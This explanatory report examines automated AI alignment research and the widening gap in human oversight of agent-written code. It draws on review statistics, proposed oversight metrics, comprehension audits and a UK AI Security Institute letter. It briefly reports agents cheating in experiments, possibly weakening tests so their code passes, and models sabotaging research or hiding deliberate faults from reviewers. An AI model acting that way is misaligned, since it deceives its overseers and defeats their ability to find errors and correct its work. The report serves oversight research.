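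Leike is optimistic but agrees that the hard part remains unsolved. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. He doesn't think this has to delay automation, because researchers can already measure progress in areas such as weak-to-strong supervision and the behaviour of current models. His team spends very little time choosing which research is worth doing, so automating the engineering alone would help a lot.

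A comment below Leike's post raises a problem with relying on many copies of one model. Human scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes, but copies of one model may share blind spots, just as an AI critic can share them with the model whose code it reviews. Leike suggests having the agents replicate the most interesting findings, which would catch results that arose by chance but not a misunderstanding the agents share.

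### Keeping up with capabilities

Even reliable automated alignment research might not be enough if the same agents speed up other AI research more. Leike described this risk in March 2022, in a passage that *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. He noted that experimental alignment researchers spend much of their time on the same work as other machine-learning researchers, so by the time a system could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating machine-learning research as a whole.

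Suppose that, without AI assistance, a company would take four years to build a dangerous model and three years to do the safety research needed to handle it. The safety research would finish a year before the model arrived. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but makes safety research only 1.2 times as fast, the model arrives after two years and the safety research takes two and a half, so it finishes six months late.

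Carlsmith gives reasons to expect AI agents to help capability research more than alignment research. Capability research has more scores that agents can try to improve, while some alignment research has no test at all. But models that cheat or flatter also hinder capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to solve some of the same problems.

The available figures are too rough to measure the difference. Leike mentions an informal poll from around November 2025, in which managers of alignment teams would have given up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. By the reasoning applied earlier to OpenAI's survey, this implies an uplift of

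100/90 ≈ 1.1 to 100/75 ≈ 1.3

on a team's output. The median answer from OpenAI's research organisation, 40%, implied about 1.7. But OpenAI asked a year later, about better models and at a different company, so the gap may have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI's researchers also credited its coding agent with some ideas for pretraining and none for safety monitoring, though only a few people described where their ideas came from. Asking safety and capability teams at one company the same question in the same month would be more informative.

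The August study suggests where safety research could fall behind. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model has worked on something for days. Their five agents tested roughly 150 methods, or 30 each, in at most two days. If each test took three days, the same search would take the five agents

30 × 3 = 90

days. Adding agents would shorten this only if the company had the computing power to run more tests at once. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which methods will work, so that agents can save the long tests for the most promising ones.

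## Human review when AI writes most of the code

When five agents test 150 methods in two days, they also produce 150 sets of code and results for somebody to check. Once agents write most of a company's code, its engineers face this volume problem every day.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say that people have oversight of a research process to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking its outputs for errors. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve.

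Achieved oversight also differs from "oversight capacity", the oversight people could achieve with their expertise, working hours and tools. A company can have plenty of capacity and leave it unused because careful checking costs money and delays releases.

### What narrows the gap and what widens it

Automation can narrow the gap in several ways. Agents that write code and run experiments free researchers to spend more time checking. They also leave detailed logs, often including written reasoning, whereas a human engineer may never write her reasons down. Other AI systems can watch agents continuously, which would be impractical with human employees, few of whom would accept it. If agents come to make fewer errors than people, their work will need less checking.

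AI agents produce more code, experiments and decisions that need review. Researchers who no longer write the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it, and a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to review the work. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential, because the next model may be a much bigger step than the last.

Several of these effects can either help or hinder oversight. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may use the time they save to advance capabilities instead of checking, which would add to the work that needs oversight.

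A hypothetical team produces 100 code changes a week, each of which takes half an hour to review properly. Agents then double the team's output, while the reviewers' hours stay the same.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 100 | 200 |
| Review needed | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| Review time available | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Review done | 50 hours | 60 hours at most |
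| Oversight gap | None | 40 hours at least |

The reviewers now work harder and properly review 120 changes instead of 100, but the other 80 do not get a proper review. If they respond to the backlog by approving every change after 12 minutes, they spend only 40 hours a week on review, and the gap between the time needed and the time spent grows to 60 hours.

A tool that cuts a proper review from 30 minutes to 18 would close the gap. Moving 40 hours from coding to review would also close it, if the agents have saved that much time. But if the reviewers stop writing code, lose touch with it and need 45 minutes for a proper review, their 60 hours cover only 80 of the 200 changes.

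### Why a flat revert rate proves little

A company might not notice the gap, because the easiest figures to count can look normal. One is the revert rate, the share of merged changes that programmers later undo.

In the same hypothetical team, 10 of the original 100 changes are faulty. Reviewers reject 8 of these, and the team merges the remaining 92 changes, including the other 2 faulty ones. Someone later notices one of these faults and reverts the change, so the revert rate is 1 in 92, or 1.1%.

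After output doubles, 20 of the 200 changes are faulty. The hurried reviewers catch only 12, so the team merges 188 changes, 8 of them faulty. The team later notices only 2 of those 8, because finding a fault after merging also takes time and familiarity with the code, and the team now has less of both. The revert rate is 2 in 188, which is still 1.1%, and the share of changes merged has risen only from 92% to 94%. But the number of faults that stay in the code has risen from one a week to six.

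Programmers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and agents make repairs easy. Some faults never cause a visible failure. For example, an error in how a program prepares training data may only make the resulting model a little worse or change how it behaves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that nobody may ever detect such flaws, and that fixing them is expensive because the company has to retrain the model.

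Chan and colleagues suggest a more direct check, in which a company looks back at AI-generated work, counts the defects and sorts them by how much oversight each piece received. The results could be misleading. Reviewers presumably spend longer on changes that look risky, so closely reviewed work could have more defects than work nobody read. A company could avoid this problem by choosing some changes at random for an extra-thorough review and recording what it finds.

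### Almost three times the code, about as many comments

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that code review was under strain in open-source AI projects on GitHub. They covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, since much AI use leaves no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024.

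People still reviewed most pull requests, including those with detected AI use. Among pull requests with no detected AI use, the share that got at least one formal review from another person held steady at about 80%. Among those with detected AI use, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from a few people who submit many pull requests.

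However, reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level on pull requests without detected AI use, and to 36% on those with it. These figures cover only reviewed pull requests, so skipped reviews alone do not explain the decline.

One can combine these figures in a rough calculation that Bodkin and colleagues don't make. If everyone's code had grown as much as the median contributor's, to 2.83 times its old volume, the total number of comments would be between

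2.83 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 and 2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

times what it was. On these assumptions, reviewers comment about as much as they used to, or slightly more, but spread it over nearly three times as much code. This is what one would expect if the time for review hardly grew, as in the hypothetical team.

Comments per line can fall without review getting worse. Agents may write long, repetitive code, such as tests, that needs little comment. AI code reviewers may also catch small problems before people see them. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves no comments. Bodkin and colleagues can't separate these explanations from reduced attention, and they call the decline only suggestive.

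Review was weakest for 42 accounts that use automation to submit many pull requests, with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but less than 30% at the lowest point in the later period. In repositories that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%. Only 3% to 7% of the 42 accounts' pull requests received any comment on a specific line, compared with 20% to 26% of everyone else's.

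These accounts qualified by volume, whether or not they used AI, and some of their pull requests may be routine updates that don't need a close look. Still, they give some idea of what happens when one account submits more than people can read. If AI companies move towards large groups of agents working under one person, the companies' code may resemble the work of these accounts more than an ordinary contributor's.

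### "I myself barely look at raw code anymore"

AI companies don't publish equivalent figures on how closely people read code, so the evidence from inside them is mostly what staff have chosen to share. Bodkin and colleagues collected several of these remarks. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research driven by models. He barely looks at raw code himself. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to have a second copy of Astra read what the first one produced. By his account, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

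An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and put Anthropic on the third step, moving towards the fourth. On the third step, automatic reviews do much of the checking and people get involved only in exceptional cases. On the fourth, there may be thousands of agents, and Claude starts most of them.

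A few people's remarks can't show how common this is, and people who worry about it have more reason to write about it. But the remarks come from two companies and describe much the same change, and Cherny did not present it as a problem.

A decline in human code review may not be a problem if reading code becomes as rarely necessary as reading machine code is now. Programmers once wrote instructions close to the ones a processor carries out. They now write in higher-level languages, and a program called a compiler translates their work into machine code that hardly anyone reads. Chan and colleagues use this analogy to show how automation can let people build more complex software that still does roughly what they want.

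The analogy is weak because agents are harder to trust than compilers. A compiler follows fixed rules and has so few bugs that a wrong result almost always comes from a mistake in the programmer's own code. An agent has to guess what a plain-English request leaves out, and it may guess wrong. Agents also cheated in experiments by Epoch AI and Anthropic, which suggests that an agent may weaken a test so that its code passes. People could reasonably stop reading agents' code if they had as much reason to trust it as they have to trust a compiler's output, but the remarks from OpenAI suggest that they stopped because there was too much of it.

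### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Someone who has stopped reading code could start again if something went wrong, but only if she still knew how. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make a system harder to supervise, because the people supervising it no longer practise the work and get worse at it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes randomised experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI left developers with a weaker understanding of the concepts and made them worse at reading and debugging code. On average, developers who used AI were not significantly faster either.

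This result matters for oversight because reviewers need to be able to read and debug code. Bainbridge's argument is about experts who lose a skill, whereas the developers in these experiments never fully acquired it. An AI company could have both problems in sequence. Its senior engineers learned to program by hand and may keep much of that knowledge for years, even if it fades, but their replacements may have worked with agents from the start.

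Learning one library is a small part of becoming an engineer, and the experiments can't show how much skill people lose or fail to gain over a career. People who direct agents all day may also get better at other skills useful for oversight, such as writing precise specifications or spotting results that are too good to be true. Shen and Tamkin advise adopting AI carefully enough that people still learn, especially where safety depends on their skill.

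### Measures of oversight

Since an AI company can't tell from its output whether oversight is keeping up, it needs to measure oversight itself. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI R&D and its effects. Six of them are especially relevant here, though each could miss something important:

| Metric | What a company would record | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on review and on other work | Whether they understood what they read |
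| High-stakes decisions | How far staff relied on AI when, say, starting a large training run | Reliance that staff don't notice or report |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Approvals that people give without looking |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Attempts that nobody detects |
| Defects by level of oversight | Errors in AI-generated work, sorted by how closely people checked it | Errors that nobody has found yet |
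| Red-teaming | How often checks catch a model that has instructions to sabotage research | Whether a model would try this without instructions |

The metrics are more useful together. More reliance on AI for important decisions might be fine on its own, but would be alarming if defects in AI-generated work were also rising. A fall in subversion incidents is good news only if red-teaming shows that the company's checks still catch most attempts.

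Chan and colleagues consider the permission lists, time records and survey on high-stakes decisions the easiest oversight metrics to start with, and the study of defects the hardest. Some results could embarrass a company or help a competitor, so the researchers suggest companies might share these only with auditors or government officials.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that a company could collect all of this and carry on as before, because the metrics don't include a level at which it should stop. They add that defects and incidents show up only after oversight has failed.

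### Questioning the people responsible

One proposed alternative is the comprehension audit, in which independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. The research might be a finished experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and it counts as one contribution even if hundreds of agents produced it.

The auditors first study the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the team. They then call a meeting on such short notice that no one has time to learn what they should already have known. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. They follow up when an answer sounds rehearsed. Team members may use an AI assistant to find a file, but they have to answer the questions themselves. They also have to say if they learned something only after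 approving the work.

No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer questions about each important point. The auditors don't mark a team down for poor scientific judgement, or for failing to explain behaviour in a trained model that nobody in the field can explain. In a fictional case that Claude Fable wrote and Bodkin and colleagues edited, a team takes a shortcut to meet a deadline and still passes, because its members understand the system, including the part they put off. In another, a team answers general questions about its design well but fails on a follow-up question.

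A single critical gap is enough to fail the audit. The team must then stop developing the work, and the company must hold back any system that depends on it, even from internal use, until auditors confirm that somebody understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. If the gap is smaller, the team passes on the condition that it fixes the gap by a deadline. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals are not supposed to be penalized.

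Auditors can examine only a small sample. If a share *f* of contributions would fail and the auditors pick *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 10%, it takes 22 audits to reach a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least this size, with no binding consequences for failures. Passing all 22 audits would be only partly reassuring, because a company's true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 13%.

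They estimate that the pilot would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours in total, and company staff about 150 hours, not counting onboarding and access to the company's systems. Each audit would therefore take about 45 hours of auditors' time and 7 hours of staff time, a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

The larger burden would be the time people spend keeping up with their agents so that they could pass the audits. The hypothetical team could need another 40 hours of review every week, or have to make fewer changes. Binding audits would therefore slow research down wherever people now approve work they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues intend this slowdown, and describe the audits as an early warning and a safety brake. The slowdown also gives companies a reason to resist the audits or weaken them.

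Nobody has tried the method at an AI company, so it isn't clear how well auditors can tell understanding from fluent talk. The pilot might not show this either, because if auditors found few gaps, either staff could understand their work or the audit could be bad at finding gaps. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and those an AI company pays or lets in voluntarily may hesitate to fail it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to let them test what staff understand.

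Someone who can explain every design decision may still miss one wrong line among thousands, particularly if a model deliberately put it there and hid it well. Audits would help most against the more ordinary danger that nobody understands the work well enough to notice a fault. Expecting an audit might also make teams more careful, since an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) found that people check an automated system's work more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision.

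### The AI Security Institute's letter

The directors of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, described the problem in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The government published the letter the next day.

Inc. Russia reports a warning that using AI to develop new models could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the same people as saying that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

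The directors think the danger begins before full automation. Inc. Russia reports that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect how the next models develop. Roon's description of one copy of Astra reading another's work suggests that OpenAI has already begun handing checking to AI systems.

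The letter draws on three years of research at the Institute, but much of its evidence about automation comes from the AI companies themselves, including Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. One of the companies' figures resembles another of Chan and colleagues' metrics, the share of research spending that goes on computing power. In September, OpenAI's researchers used agents that would have cost outside customers about twice the researchers' salaries. If agents and salaries were the only costs, computing would make up about two thirds of the total. The true share could be much lower, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices and the comparison leaves out the stock it gives its staff. But the comparison also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which would raise the share.

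The directors want outsiders to be able to see more. Inc. Russia reports that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments could learn late what the models can do. The Institute plans to draft voluntary standards for monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

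De Zoete and Burnikell believe that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but they "remain highly uncertain" about it, The Straits Times reports. They don't know when progress will speed up or by how much. They think it could slow down if computing power or new training data run short, or because models can't interpret ambiguous results by themselves. That last weakness would also hamper oversight, because models that have it can't be relied on to check how other models interpret such results.
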